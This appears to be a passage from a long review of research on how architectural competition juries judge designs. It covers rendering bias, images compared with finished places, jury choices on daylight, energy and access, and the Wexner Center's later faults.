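In *Appearances can be deceiving* (2013), Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney could test their participants, which gave them a better measure than a jury's verdict. They filmed an instructor giving the same short scientific explanation in two ways. In one video she stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke fluently without notes. In the other she slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Students who watched the fluent version expected to remember more and thought better of the instructor, but they did not learn significantly more.

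A short clip might leave little time for delivery to matter, so Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues used a 22-minute lecture in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*. The fluent instructor again got better ratings, but test scores didn't differ consistently. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues came to the same conclusion in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. But Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) found in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* that fluent delivery can improve learning as well.

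That isn't very surprising, because bored students stop listening. The evidence is stronger for the effect on confidence than for the effect on learning, which seems to be small or to depend on the lecture. This is the most relevant of the experiments to grading explanations, because the students were judging whether they had learned from an explanation, and many misjudged it even though they had been given the whole explanation.

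### Experts and laypeople

Training helped the engineering students judge how well products work. The rankings of the 21 graduate students among the 91 came closer than the undergraduates' to a baseline that Detchprohm and colleagues had compiled from specifications and customer reviews. But the experimenters found no significant difference between the two groups in how strongly the drawings were related to their rankings, though with only 21 graduates they could easily have missed a modest one.

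In the plaza experiment, 40 of the 132 raters had some design training. Their coherence ratings stayed about the same across all four simulations, while the other raters' coherence ratings changed with every simulation. The trained group's small size could explain some of this steadiness, since real differences are harder to detect in a small group. It can't explain all of it, because the same 40 people's beauty ratings did shift. They rated the crude versions less beautiful than laypeople did, and their beauty ratings rose more with realism.

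Kau and colleagues also report that laypeople agreed with one another more than designers did, especially about beauty. That comparison is weak because they measured agreement by the standard error, which shrinks as a group grows. With 92 laypeople and 40 designers, the designers' standard error would be about 1.5 times as large even if the two groups' ratings were equally spread out.

Musical expertise made little difference in most of the experiments. Tsay's professionals and novices scored nearly the same, and Mehr and colleagues found that a test of musical hearing didn't predict who would pick the winners. In the violin experiment, the six professional violinists and violists did better than people who had never played, but only when they judged by sound alone. With so few professionals, this is weak evidence at most.

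In *Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction between evaluators' musical experience and auditory-visual integration*, Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025) asked 301 people to pick the winners of Japanese brass band competitions. Musicians who were not brass band players picked 49.5% of the winners from silent video. Brass band players showed no sight-over-sound effect, but they couldn't pick the winners by ear either, so the result doesn't show that their experience protected them from judging by appearance.

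Training seems to help people judge things they have learned to read, such as how a plan fits together or whether a mechanism will work. These experiments show no sign that it stops the picture from influencing how beautiful they find a design. If the same holds for competition juries, architects can usefully explain floor plans to the lay members but can't be relied on to disregard a sunset in a rendering. However, jurors usually have decades of practice, and these experimenters mostly tested students and people with some training.

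### From seconds to days

Most of these judgements took seconds or minutes. The jury Svensson watched in Hagfors spent about forty hours on four school designs, or about ten hours each. In that time jurors can check a picture against the plans, and a colleague can point out the missing ventilation ducts. Jurors can also use the time to find reasons for a choice they made in the first minute. Nobody in the experiments above deliberated in a group, so the results don't favour either possibility.

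Juries don't always have ten hours per entry, though. If Helsinki's jurors had spent forty hours on their 624 first-stage entries, each entry would have got less than four minutes. A first round is therefore much more like the experiments than a final is, and an entry eliminated in the first round for its poor pictures doesn't get the longer look that finalists do.

The effect sizes won't carry over directly either. Kudrowitz and colleagues compared good sketches with poor ones, and much of the factor of 2.3 may come from that wide range. Five finalists with €50,000 each can all hire a competent illustrator, and if their pictures are about equally good, picture quality can't affect the result much. Quality probably varies more among 624 offices working at their own expense. To measure the effect in a real jury, an organiser would have to commission strong and weak renderings of the same schemes,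 swap them between several juries, and give each jury a few days to decide.

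## Project images compared with photographs of the finished places

Kau and colleagues had no finished plaza to compare with their pictures. Once a place is built, anyone can photograph it from the same viewpoint as the illustration, but few researchers have done this.

### Twelve finished projects

*What you see is not always what you get* (Downes and Lange, 2015) compares 28 images of twelve landscape and architecture projects with photographs of the finished places. The projects, all in Sheffield or Dublin, included a suburban park, a play space, a waterside plaza and university buildings. The images had shown the public what was planned. They weren't specifically competition entries, so any lesson for juries is indirect.

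Downes and Lange chose projects that had gone through no major redesign after the images appeared, so a redesign can't explain the differences they found. This choice probably also makes the gap smaller than it would be in a random sample, which would include heavily redesigned projects.

The researchers first looked for published photographs, but these showed the sites from different viewpoints than the project images. So they took their own during one week in August 2010, holding the camera about 1.6 metres above the ground. They laid a transparent copy of each photograph over the matching image to find the closest fit, then traced the buildings, trees, lamps and street furniture in both. They left out bird's-eye views, since the public can't usually get to those viewpoints.

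Taking their own photographs had another advantage, because architects' photographs also make buildings look better than they are. In Places Journal's *Digital Deception* (2013), the architect Belmont Freeman describes photographing a new public building he had designed and listing the things to "fix" in Photoshop afterwards. A rendering could match an edited photograph like that and still differ from the building.

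The images most often left out street clutter, such as railings, traffic lights, signs, bins, bollards and security cameras. The image of Jessop West, a University of Sheffield building, left out the overhead tram wires and the railings along the street. The image of Chimney Park, a play space in Dublin's docklands, showed none of the traffic on the road beside it, which would matter more to a parent than a missing bin.

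Some images showed a project from where nobody would stop to look at it, such as the middle of a busy road, a tram line or a body of water. Perspective was most reliable when the designers had placed a computer model in a photograph of the site. In the image of Tudor Square in Sheffield, the illustrator had inserted the existing buildings one by one, at angles that don't match the real ones. All the images showed dry weather and most showed sunshine, usually in late spring or summer. The August photographs therefore roughly matched the season in the images, and January photographs would have differed more.

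Downes and Lange published their full notes on one image, of Father Collins Park in Dublin. It shows the park from a viewpoint in the water, under a cloudless sky. The paving is shiny, unlike the real paving, and the lamps, bins and electrical boxes are missing. The wind turbine differs greatly in size from the real one, though the notes don't record whether it is larger or smaller. The real park looks better than the image in one respect, because a thick band of reeds along the promenade softens the hard concrete edge, where the illustrator drew only a few thin ones.

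This study was qualitative, and for most of the faults it does not report how many images had them. Downes and Lange also did not measure how viewers reacted to the differences, which they left to future research, so it is unknown whether seeing the tram wires would have changed anyone's opinion of Jessop West.

### Glass and daylight

Misrepresenting daylight in a project image is more serious than leaving out a litter bin, because daylight affects how well the building works. In *How daylight representation in architectural competitions images can lead to an erroneous interpretation of projects*, Paule and Pereira (2021) compared competition images of three buildings in Lyon's Confluence district with Google Street View, and an interior view of the University of Lausanne's Geopolis building with their own photograph.

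The clearest case is the regional government's headquarters in Lyon, designed by Christian de Portzamparc. In the competition image, the atrium's glass front is almost invisible and the inside looks as bright as the sunny street. In Street View photographs, the same glass looks dark and opaque.

Glass usually looks reflective from outside by day because the reflection is brighter than the room behind it. Suppose the sky is 50 times as bright as the atrium, and the glass reflects 10% of the light and lets 80% through. If the atrium has a brightness of 1, the reflected sky has a brightness of 5 and the atrium seen through the glass has a brightness of 0.8, so a passer-by mostly sees sky. After dark, with the lights on inside, the glass looks transparent again.

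The competition image of another Lyon building, by the Japanese architect Kengo Kuma, shows pale, partly transparent windows. The real ones are dark, and sun blinds give the façade a chequered look that the image lacks. At Geopolis, the competition image shows a glazed roof that is dimmer than the windows at the back of the hall, which Paule and Pereira consider impossible. Their photograph of the finished hall shows electric lights on throughout, and they conclude that it gets little daylight. This is weak evidence because people also leave lights on in bright rooms, whereas a light meter reading would have settled the question.

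They had no photograph for their last example, an entry in a competition called Blue Factory, so they darkened the competition image and argued that people would see the real space more like that. They may be right, but they compared the competition image only with their own edited version of it.

Paule and Pereira write that competition images are almost always overexposed, but their few hand-picked examples can't show how common this is. They work for Estia, a building-physics consultancy in Lausanne, so they know the subject well but also have a professional interest in clients taking daylight seriously. They acknowledge that a Street View picture depends on the weather and the camera settings. Cameras also handle strong contrast less well than the eye does, so a pedestrian in Lyon may see slightly more of the atrium than the photograph shows. The basic point about glass still holds because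 it follows from how glass reflects light.

### Mistakes and flattery

Many differences between a picture and a place have innocent causes. Downes and Lange point out that designers usually work out the planting in detail after the images are finished, and that clients often cut it when money runs short. Other developers build on neighbouring sites. Illustrators have to show some material on the ground before anyone has chosen one, and polished granite may later need roughening so that people don't slip in the rain. Even the bins may be missing partly because a picture with fewer objects takes less time to make.

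Honest mistakes, unlike flattery, should make a place look worse about as often as they make it look better. The thin reeds in Father Collins Park fit that pattern. The weather doesn't, since chance is very unlikely to produce 28 dry scenes out of 28 in Sheffield and Dublin. The clutter doesn't fit either, because the illustrators removed it far more readily than they added it.

Another way to check an image is to compare it with the plan of the same project, which rules out later budget cuts and redesigns as causes of any mismatch. For *Säljande overklighet* ("Selling Unreality"), their bachelor's thesis in landscape architecture in Sweden, Anderson and Jörgensen (2015) checked four images against the plans, the local climate and the position of the sun. Three images came from winning competition entries, for Kiruna, Gävle and Burlöv, and the fourth from an ongoing commission in Lund. The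 students did not look at finished places.

None of the four images fully matched its plan. In the Gävle image, the viewer hovers above the river and sees a bus stop and a café that shouldn't fit in the frame. The Burlöv image has a much narrower traffic lane than the plan and only one car, in an area meant for cars and pedestrians to share. It also has far fewer trees than the plan, which may be carelessness or a way to keep the view clear. In the Kiruna image, the sky suggests the sun is in the south-east, but the shadows suggest it is in the south-west. In the Lund image, cherry trees bloom in light from the north-west, where the sun is only around sunset near midsummer.

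Inconsistent sunlight benefits nobody much, so these last two look like mistakes. A likely reason, according to a landscape architect the students interviewed, is that a separate visualisation firm often makes the picture and the designers may not have time to check it. Some of the mismatches may also mean little, because the plans varied in detail and a rough plan may not fix the position of every tree.

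The students came to think that errors in sun, shadow and tree position mattered more than decoration such as balloons and animals, which they had expected to be the main problem, because viewers don't notice these errors. The Burlöv image shows a hare and seven butterflies flying in a row, but hardly anyone will expect to see such a row of butterflies on a real town square. A juror would have to check a compass direction to discover that a café terrace will be in the shade. The same reasoning suggests worrying more about how bright the rooms look than about the permanent sunshine, which Sheffield residents can discount.

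They then corrected two of the images, adding cars, bins, electrical cabinets and planting beds for the trees. The corrections changed the images less than expected, and they thought the new versions still conveyed the mood and were more believable. If so, architects give up little by being accurate. But this was the opinion of the two people who made the corrections, and no jury or member of the public compared the versions.

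Critics of renderings can exaggerate as well. Anderson and Jörgensen report that the journalist Fredrik Falk counted 52 cars and 2,200 pedestrians in the images for Nya Slussen, a rebuilt traffic interchange in Stockholm. He contrasted the number of cars with the 33,500 a day that planners expected on its road bridges. But 33,500 cars a day is about 23 a minute. If each takes half a minute to cross the view, an accurate picture would show about a dozen on average. Falk's better argument was that the images made streets look like car-free squares, although planners expected at least 13,000 vehicles a day on them.

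### How image-makers describe the work

The people who make these images are fairly open about flattering the projects. For *Rendering Affective Atmospheres*, Mélix and Christmann (2022) collected 687 exterior renderings of two huge private developments, Hudson Yards in New York and Eko Atlantic in Lagos, and interviewed four image-makers, two of whom had worked on Hudson Yards. One said his team tries to make reflections realistic, but "we'll push it to the best-case scenario". He also thought that clients mostly influence what the picture leaves out, because there are things they don't want people talking about. Another wanted to limit the viewer's imagination as much as possible, so that nobody pictures an alternative.

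But the first image-maker reported that clients had become keener on realism over the previous five to ten years, because they didn't want buyers to arrive and feel let down. An architect who enters a competition has less to fear than a developer who has to face buyers, because the competition's client can compare the picture with a building only if the entry wins, and then only years later.

Bern (2023), in *Myths and imaginaries in architectural competitions*, analysed 92 images of proposals for Oslo's waterfront. They came from four competitions and two similar procedures in which developers paid a few invited firms for proposals. Most of the images showed bright summer days, and most of those that showed the water at a suitable scale included at least one kayak. There were hardly any cars, and nobody used a cane or a wheelchair. Only two people of colour appeared, although immigrants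 and their Norwegian-born children made up a third of Oslo's population.

The final-round images for Oslo's new National Museum differed from the others by placing each design in a photograph of the real city, with construction cranes, trams and dirty snow. This made the surroundings more realistic, but Bern still found the museum itself as idealised as the buildings in the other images.

The similarity of these pictures may limit how much they distort the judging. Sunshine and kayaks can't do much to change the ranking if they appear in every entry. Mélix and Christmann sorted the Hudson Yards images into 19 types and the Eko Atlantic images into 18, and many of the types were alike despite the distance between the two cities.

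Brightening the interiors, however, helps some designs more than others. It does little for a room with plenty of daylight but can make a gloomy one look almost as good. If every office brightens its pictures, none gains an unfair advantage in illustration, but jurors can no longer see the difference between a well-lit design and a dark one. Showing glass as transparent similarly favours designs with a lot of it. None of these studies tested whether such effects have changed a jury's verdict.

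### Images as persuasion

A senior architect whom Bern interviewed found it laughable to compare a finished building with its renderings. The serious argument behind this reaction is that architects haven't settled most of the details when they enter a competition, and the client will change others, so no picture could predict the result. A rendering can convey the idea and mood of a scheme, while the plans and calculations supply the facts.

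In *What this MVRDV Rendering Says About Architecture and the Media*, published by Failed Architecture, Mark Minkjan used an image by the Dutch practice MVRDV to argue that renderings hide the ugly sides of architecture and that the press reprints them uncritically. Knikker and Davidson (2016) replied for the firm in *In Defense of Renders and Trees On Top of Skyscrapers*. By Bern's account, they argued that a rendering translates technical drawings into something clients and users can understand. This is a benefit, since most people can't read a floor plan and a jury with lay members needs a way to involve them.

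A rendering can also make a building look duller than it turns out to be. Architizer's *How MVRDV Uses Renderings to Push the Boundaries of Design* quotes Knikker and Davidson recalling that the first rendering of their rock museum in Roskilde, Denmark, was less than half as colourful as the real façade. An outside firm had made it, and MVRDV later brought the work in-house to keep image-makers closer to the designers. Another Dutch practice, Mecanoo, publishes its renderings beside photographs of the finished buildings, according to Archinect's *Render vs Reality*. A firm choosing its own examples will pick the good matches, but these still show that a close match is possible.

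Whether the defence works depends on what viewers take a picture to mean. The two landscape architects in the Swedish thesis disagreed about this. One thought an image should convey the feeling of a place and needn't match reality in every respect. The other thought everything in a photorealistic image must be buildable, because viewers infer from the realism that the designers have already decided everything. Freeman's view is similar to the second architect's. He accepts idealised drawings as a normal way to win over clients, but thinks that imitating a photograph turns persuasion into deception, because people have learned to trust photographs.

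The defence is also hard to reconcile with how competitions work. One presumption behind planning competitions, according to *Sights Beyond Illusions* (Merikoski, 2020), is that people can judge the quality of a design from the drawings. If a rendering conveys only a mood, a juror shouldn't treat its bright atrium as evidence of daylight. A jury could use the pictures to understand the concept and assess the daylight from other material. But a first-round jury with a few minutes per entry may have little else to judge by.

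Less realistic pictures would remove the false precision, and Downes and Lange discuss guidelines for more honest ones. But even a rough sketch can have too much influence. In *More Than Meets the Eye*, Raaphorst (2019) describes how a Rotterdam city planner drew a raised park on a paper napkin in a community centre's bar. The park was to arch over railway tracks and warehouse roofs, and the idea quickly won public and political support. Later the city no longer needed the tracks, and an ordinary park at ground level would have been enough. The municipality and the developer kept the raised park anyway because they found the image so compelling, even though nobody could have mistaken the napkin sketch for a photograph. Rotterdam did get a park, along with a dike and a shopping centre, so the result wasn't obviously bad.

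## Jury choices checked against daylight, energy and access

Flattering pictures do little harm if juries still choose good buildings. To check whether juries do, researchers have used the drawings to compare winning and losing designs in a handful of competitions, mostly for schools in Austria and Norway.

### Sixty-four designs for an Austrian school

Pont, Kiesel and colleagues (2012), in *A critical case study of decision criteria in architectural competitions*, studied a competition to renovate and extend a school campus in Lower Austria. The brief capped the cost at €11.5 million and called for special attention to energy efficiency and sustainability. The jury's stated criteria also included energy efficiency.

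Nine jurors judged 64 entries in rounds. In the first round, an entry survived if at least one juror favoured it. Twenty-six entries had no supporter, and the jury dropped them without giving reasons. It dropped 24 more in the second round and seven in the third, with a short statement on each, and then ranked the remaining seven. Entrants could also submit folders with detailed descriptions, but the jury based its ranking on models and posters alone.

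Pont and colleagues compared the result with two measures of their own. For the first, they searched the text of every entry for twelve topics, such as insulation, renewable energy, shading and daylight. An entry earned more points for describing a detailed solution than for just mentioning a topic, up to a maximum of 24. The winner scored 4, the runner-up 2 and the third-placed design 1. The highest-scoring entry got 22, but the jury dropped it in the second round.

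These scores look bad for the jury, but they rate the architects' texts, and an architect can write well about insulation and still draw a building that wastes heat. Two of the topics, fire safety and accessibility, also have little to do with ecology. The second measure, the calculated heat each design would need per square metre of floor in a year, comes closer to performance. Pont and colleagues calculated it for 13 designs: the jury's final seven and those with the best texts. The table shows eight of them. Compactness here is the building's volume divided by its outer surface area, so a higher figure means a more compact building.

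| Design | Jury's verdict | Text score (of 24) | Heating demand (kWh per m² a year) | Compactness (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 48 | Winner | 4 | 29.7 | 3.2 |
| No. 08 | Second | 2 | 18.1 | 7.5 |
| No. 21 | Third | 1 | 37.4 | 2.9 |
| No. 60 | In the final seven | 17 | 27.2 | 3.3 |
| No. 11 | Dropped in round 3 | 18 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| No. 44 | Dropped in round 2 | 22 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| No. 40 | Dropped in round 1 | 21 | 30.9 | 3.4 |
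| No. 13 | Dropped in round 1 | 18 | 21.2 | 6.0 |

The second-placed design had the lowest heating demand of the 13, and the third-placed design had the highest, more than twice as much. The final seven averaged 29.6, almost the same as the 28.7 of the six rejected designs, so the jury seems to have chosen much as it would have if it had ignored energy. The scores for the designs' texts also have almost no correlation with heating demand. The jury didn't simply reward the greenest text, which would have meant picking the second-worst of the 13 buildings.

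The calculation has serious limits. The posters gave so little detail about construction that Pont and colleagues had to assume the same insulation for every design. They used one standard for new walls, roofs and windows and a weaker one for renovated parts, so an architect who had planned thicker insulation got no credit for it. Where the plans lacked dimensions, they assumed that glass covered half of each outside wall. With insulation equal, the designs differ mainly in their shape and in how much of the old building they keep. Compactness alone accounts for about three quarters of the variation in heating demand across the 13 designs. The researchers did not calculate heating demand for another 51 entries, some of which may have been better than any in the table.

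The choice of design may also have mattered less than the insulation. By the same calculation, the existing school needed about 108 kWh per square metre, and renovating it to the assumed standard without a new design would cut that to 33. The best and worst of the 13 designs differ by only 19 kWh per square metre, so the client could get most of the saving with almost any entry. However, none of the designs met Austria's guidelines for school buildings, which set stricter limits for more compact buildings.

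Pont and colleagues cite two earlier studies that disagree. In *Effort and effectiveness considerations in computational design evaluation*, Mahdavi and El-Bellahy (2005) had architecture students model the energy performance of six competition entries for a school, mainly to find out how long novices need for such work. Pont and colleagues, whose team included Mahdavi, report that the comparison covered nine environmental indicators and that the jury had taken little note of them.

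The other study is more favourable to juries. Klooz and Dellenbach (2005) asked jury members to reassess, on defined sustainability criteria, the ten top-ranked entries in a competition for the Roll-Areal, a site in Bern. Most of the entries changed places, but the winner came first again. A random ranking would put the same entry first one time in ten, and the jury members may have been inclined to think well of the entry they had just chosen.

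### Deep classrooms in Norway

Pont and colleagues warned that the most compact designs needed to be checked carefully for daylight and natural ventilation. Norwegian juries had been choosing such designs for some time.

Leif Houck, of the Norwegian University of Life Sciences, examined 44 designs from ten school competitions held between 2009 and 2011. His paper *Are Clients, Architects and Juries Becoming Environmental?* appears in the *Proceedings of the 5th International Conference on Competitions 2014*, edited by Volker and Manzoni. From the drawings, he measured the features that limit how much daylight each school can get: the length of outside wall per class, classroom depth and proportions, ceiling height, and the number of group study rooms with a window.

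Architects use a rule of thumb that a room gets enough daylight if it is no deeper than twice its ceiling height. About half of the winning designs gave each class roughly six metres of outside wall. A normal-sized classroom that is six metres wide has to be 10 or 11 metres deep, so it would need a ceiling at least five metres high. The classroom also takes up the whole outside wall, so the group rooms get no windows.

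In seven of the ten competitions, the winner had the poorest daylight capacity of any entry. It had the best in one and ranked in between in the other two. Most of these competitions had four or five entries, so a jury choosing at random would pick the poorest in about two of the ten, and the chance of picking it in seven or more is roughly 1 in 500. On average, only a fifth of the group study rooms in the winning designs could have had direct daylight.

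Houck explains these choices as an attempt to save energy. Buildings lose heat through their outer surface, and more through windows than through insulated walls, so a compact school with little glass takes less energy to heat. Compactness and glass area are easy to calculate from drawings, and several juries calculated them. Six of the briefs included some request for daylight, but none gave a figure for it. Only one competition had a criterion that covered daylight, under the heading of health and indoor climate.

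One brief asked for high ceilings and for daylight in every workspace, from more than one direction where possible. It also asked for an environmental profile, which the jury took to mean the passive-house standard for buildings that need very little heating. The jury calculated each design's compactness and glass area and advised against using much glass. It wrote nothing about daylight, and the winning design had the poorest daylight capacity of those competing.

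Another jury did assess daylight but didn't explain its method. It rated only one of the four designs satisfactory, and that design won. The winner was the most compact of the four, with the least glass for its floor area, and by Houck's measurements it had the deepest classrooms. In a third competition, the jury thought the winner had the best solutions for teaching, though three of its classrooms had no daylight and the jury suggested adding skylights.

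The one winner with the best daylight had square classrooms in a long building running east to west. The jury praised the shape because it could collect solar heat, so even this choice doesn't show that the jury valued daylight.

Eight of the ten juries assessed energy or the environment, and they chose all seven of the worst designs for daylight, as well as the best one. The other two juries chose designs in between. This fits Houck's explanation, but two competitions are little evidence. Those two juries also, unlike others, had no members appointed by the national association of architects, so their composition may explain their choices.

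The juries seem to have gone wrong because they had a number for one quality and only verbal descriptions of another that conflicted with it. Flattering renderings aren't needed to explain the mistake. The juries had floor plans from which they could have measured the depth of a classroom, yet none of the jury reports Houck read discusses how deep and narrow most of the classrooms were. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor, who rushes the job because the owner pays for speed, has the same problem. In AI, too, correcting a grader for one bias can leave it with another.

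Architects may also have adapted to the juries. When Houck asked one client's project manager whether he had wanted a compact school with narrow classrooms, the manager answered that "these are the projects they give us". Houck thinks some offices had learned from earlier competitions what would win. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in seven competitions every losing entry had better daylight capacity than the winner.

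It is harder to say whether the juries chose the wrong schools overall. A compact school also has shorter corridors, takes up less land and may cost less to build, and a client could reasonably accept darker rooms in return. Houck didn't calculate what the brighter designs would have cost to heat. His measurements are also a proxy for daylight, since he took them from drawings and not with a light meter in the finished rooms. Still, a deliberate trade-off would be more believable if the juries had explained it. Six of them commented on daylight, but one apparently believed that light from a skylight could travel down two storeys and then turn a corner into the classrooms.

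Numerical requirements have sometimes favoured daylight. Houck cites Tostrup's history of Oslo competitions, which describes a 1948 brief for a government building that limited offices to a depth of five metres and asked for ceilings of about 3.2 metres. One competitor promised that no office would face north. Houck suspects that juries give too much weight to new values and take older ones for granted. By 2010 people generally agreed that schools should have good daylight, but they rarely wrote down what that required.

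### Access for disabled people

A juror can't see from a picture how easily a blind pupil will find the library, and no simple number measures it. Houck (2016), in *How Juries Assess Universal Design in Norwegian Architectural School Competitions*, looked at how 18 juries dealt with universal design, which means making buildings that people with and without disabilities can use.

Most of the briefs asked for access, often in a single sentence, and eight of the 18 competitions made it a criterion for the jury. All eight juries with that criterion commented on access, compared with three of the ten without it. Listing a quality as a criterion therefore seems to make juries more likely to mention it, although clients who care about access may both list it and appoint jurors who share their concern.

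Getting access assessed properly is harder. The juries commented on it for 24 of the 68 designs, and only three assessed it for every entry. A jury that notes a badly placed lift in one design and says nothing about the lifts in the other four hasn't compared the designs on access. No jury mentioned access in its final conclusion.

This may be less careless than it sounds, because Norwegian building regulations require accessible buildings whatever the jury thinks, and architects can add an accessible toilet or move a parking space after the competition. One jury remarked that all its entries could be made accessible, but that those with the clearest organisation had an advantage. Houck agrees with this approach and advises juries to concentrate on the overall layout, for example whether visitors can easily form a mental map of the building, because the layout is hard to change later. He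 didn't check the designs himself, so his study shows how often juries wrote about access, not whether they chose accessible schools.

### Checklists and the whole design

Chupin and Cucuzzella, in *Environmental standards and judgment processes*, give a reason to be cautious about the obvious response to the Norwegian results, which is to measure daylight as well, and perhaps access. They argue that in Canada environmental certificates have begun to override the other criteria. They distinguish evaluation, which assesses each part of a design separately by a fixed method, from judgement, in which jurors argue over conflicting readings of a design and decide how well its parts form a whole. Judgement uses the results of evaluation, but in their view no sum of those results can replace it.

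Chupin and Cucuzzella's examples involve LEED, a rating system that awards buildings points for environmental features. The 2008 brief for a new planetarium in Montreal required Platinum, the highest rating. They say that the press considered the winner the most conventional design, and that it met the standard mostly by technical means. The 2009 brief for the Saint-Laurent library required Gold, the next rating down. Chupin and Cucuzzella preferred a losing finalist whose details drew on the surrounding woodland, but the jury thought that design was the most at risk of missing the required points. They think the winner hides much of the forest from the street.

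Cucuzzella returned to the subject in a paper of her own in the Volker and Manzoni volume. In what is evidently the same library competition, she writes, the jury believed all the teams could reach the required rating but still chose the safer of the last two designs. She also doubts that early estimates are accurate, because they often assume ideal conditions, and she cites research in which finished green buildings fell well short of their promised energy performance. If she is right, a jury may be giving up qualities it can see in the drawings for a figure that is partly guesswork. The Austrian calculation, for example, had to assume how much of a wall was glass.

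She also suggests that some architects may keep their proposals vague so that experts have nothing definite to calculate. If so, asking a jury's experts for more measurements could push some firms further toward striking, imprecise pictures. However, she offers no evidence about the architects' motives.

The Canadian cases are weaker evidence than the Norwegian ones. The researchers looked mainly at competitions with strict certification requirements, and their belief that a better design lost rests largely on their own taste. Open debate also has weaknesses, as Cucuzzella acknowledges. She watched a jury judge four finalists for a Montreal cultural centre. The jury president favoured one, criticised the others and had the jury vote straight after his remarks. A persuasive president can probably influence a debate more easily than the result of a heat calculation.

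Cucuzzella recommends keeping technical experts off the jury and leaving certificates out of the competition, so that architects use them only as guidelines. A Finnish case suggests that jurors may then ignore expert advice. *Inside the Jury-Room* (Rönn, Braide and Koch, 2024) summarises Leif Östman's study of a competition with sustainability requirements, in which an outside expert assessed the entries but the jurors took little notice of the report. Östman concluded that jurors have to make sustainability part of their own review. The Austrian case also supports this, since the brief included energy efficiency but the jury's ranking shows no sign of it.

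Rönn and colleagues also sat in on the juries of two housing competitions in Norrköping, Sweden, which used measurement differently. The city wanted homes that produced more energy than they used, with carbon emissions from construction 40% below the national average. Two outside experts checked the calculations, and one of the seven jurors was an energy specialist. In the first competition, all four teams submitted figures that met both targets, so the jury had to decide on other grounds. Two architects on the jury pointed out clear differences in daylight and flexibility between the apartment plans, after which only two designs remained in contention.

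A threshold like this avoids the Norwegian problem as long as entries get no extra credit for beating it, because a team that has reached the target gains nothing by removing more windows. It still depends on honest figures, and the jurors' main doubt was whether to believe the teams' own calculations. Juries can also relax a threshold, as in the second competition, where no design produced more energy than it used if household electricity was included, and the jury chose a winner anyway. Rönn and colleagues aren't neutral observers, since they helped write the rules and chose two of the jurors for each competition.

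Like the UIA, the Swedish architects' association advises juries against adding up points. If eight criteria count equally, a school design with no daylight loses only an eighth of the marks, and it can make up for them with a well-designed entrance and a low price. A minimum daylight requirement would exclude the design, and technical checks before the jury meets are one way to enforce such a requirement.

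Norway already has such a minimum in its building code, which requires an average daylight factor of 2% in regularly occupied rooms. The daylight factor is the share of outdoor light that reaches a point in the room under an overcast sky. Because the requirement is an average, a bright strip beside the window can make up for a dark back row. Denmark instead requires 2% at every workplace. None of the briefs Houck read included such a figure. If the rule is applied only after the competition, the jury has already chosen the shape of the school, and making deep, narrow classrooms square means redrawing most of the plan.

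## Finished competition buildings: users, costs and case histories

Drawings can show that a classroom will be dark, but people usually learn that a roof leaks or that builders want twice the estimate only after a project goes ahead. The Wexner Center for the Arts at Ohio State University has had unusually close attention for a competition building because a researcher surveyed opinion on the competing designs and later studied the building in use.

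### The Wexner Center

The New York architect Peter Eisenman and his local partner, Richard Trott, won the competition for Ohio State's Wexner Center in 1982. *Ohio State Redesign Plan Could Threaten Part of the Eisenman-designed Wexner Center* (Templeton, 2026) names Cesar Pelli, Michael Graves and Arthur Erickson among the finalists they beat. According to Ohio State News' *Inside Wexner Center for the Arts to begin again*, the university chose the design partly because it echoed campus history. One section recalls an armory that once stood on the site, and a white metal grid runs through the building like unfinished scaffolding.

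Jack Nasar and Junmo Kang asked members of the public to judge the five entries by the jury's own criteria. In their 1989 paper, *A Post-Jury Evaluation*, the winning design ranked third or fourth. A design chosen at random would rank third on average, so by this measure the jury did no better than chance. The survey shows that the jury and the public had different tastes, at least in this competition. But the public was also judging competition entries rather than buildings in use, so the survey can't show which design would have made the best arts center.

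Nasar (1999), in *Design by competition*, surveyed the public again after the Wexner Center opened and carried out a post-occupancy evaluation, which he called "Working in a Work of Art". He argues that competitions and signature architecture too often produce "costly eyesores that do not work", and he recommends surveying the public before the jury decides. "Eyesores" and "do not work" are separate complaints, and water running down a gallery wall is less open to dispute than whether the building is ugly. According to AIA's *Aronoff Center* (2025), a guide from the American Institute of Architects, a typical post-occupancy evaluation puts health, safety and security first, then function and workflow, and psychological and cultural effects last.

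Ohio State University Libraries' *Wexner Center* lists the building's faults as too much sunlight, temperature swings and water seeping down the walls. These faults are serious in a museum because strong light fades works on paper and changes in humidity can crack paint. The center closed its galleries for a three-year renovation and reopened them in autumn 2005, sixteen years after the building was completed. Wexner Center for the Arts' *Introducing Free Gallery Admission* (2005) gives the renovation's cost as $15.8 million. The Lantern, the university's student newspaper, gave $15.3 million, and the libraries' page gives $10 million.

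That money paid for a new screening room and improvements to the film theater and the shop, as well as for correcting mistakes. A spokesperson told The Lantern that any museum needs upgrades after 15 or 16 years. None of these sources gives separate costs for the corrections and the improvements.

The jury could have foreseen some of the trouble. The design clearly showed a wall of enormous windows, which lets far more daylight into the galleries than a traditional museum would. Similarly, the Norwegian juries had floor plans that showed the deep classrooms. But leaks usually depend on joints and seals that nobody draws for a competition, so even a jury that ignored presentation could hardly have predicted them.

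It isn't clear that the competition had much to do with the leaks either. Eisenman's later Aronoff Center, at the University of Cincinnati, also had leaks and barriers to access, AIA reports. Yale hired Louis Kahn directly for its 1953 art gallery, and The Architect's Newspaper reports that condensation there corroded the steel of the window wall and numerous panes failed. ArtsJournal's *Do-Over* reports that some architects find leaks unsurprising in a building as experimental as the Wexner Center. If they are right, the university would have run much the same risk by hiring Eisenman directly. Competitions could still increase the risk by favouring experimental designs, but two other leaky buildings are too few to show whether they do.

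*Towards a human centered approach to art museum design* examined additions to four American museums, using staff surveys, interviews and visitors' reviews. The additions did not improve working conditions for employees, many of whom still worked in windowless rooms, often in basements. One of the four, the Nelson-Atkins Museum in Kansas City, had chosen its architect through a competition, while the Art Institute of Chicago had hired Renzo Piano directly. Museums seem to neglect their offices however they choose an architect, perhaps because visitors and donors never see them.

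Opinion is still divided on whether the jury chose well with the Wexner Center. In 2024 the architect Robert A.M. Stern listed it among 15 postmodern landmarks-in-waiting. Two years later, Templeton reports, the university was planning a new campus entrance that could require demolishing part of the building, with a vote possible in March 2027.

### Forty competitions and their largest entries

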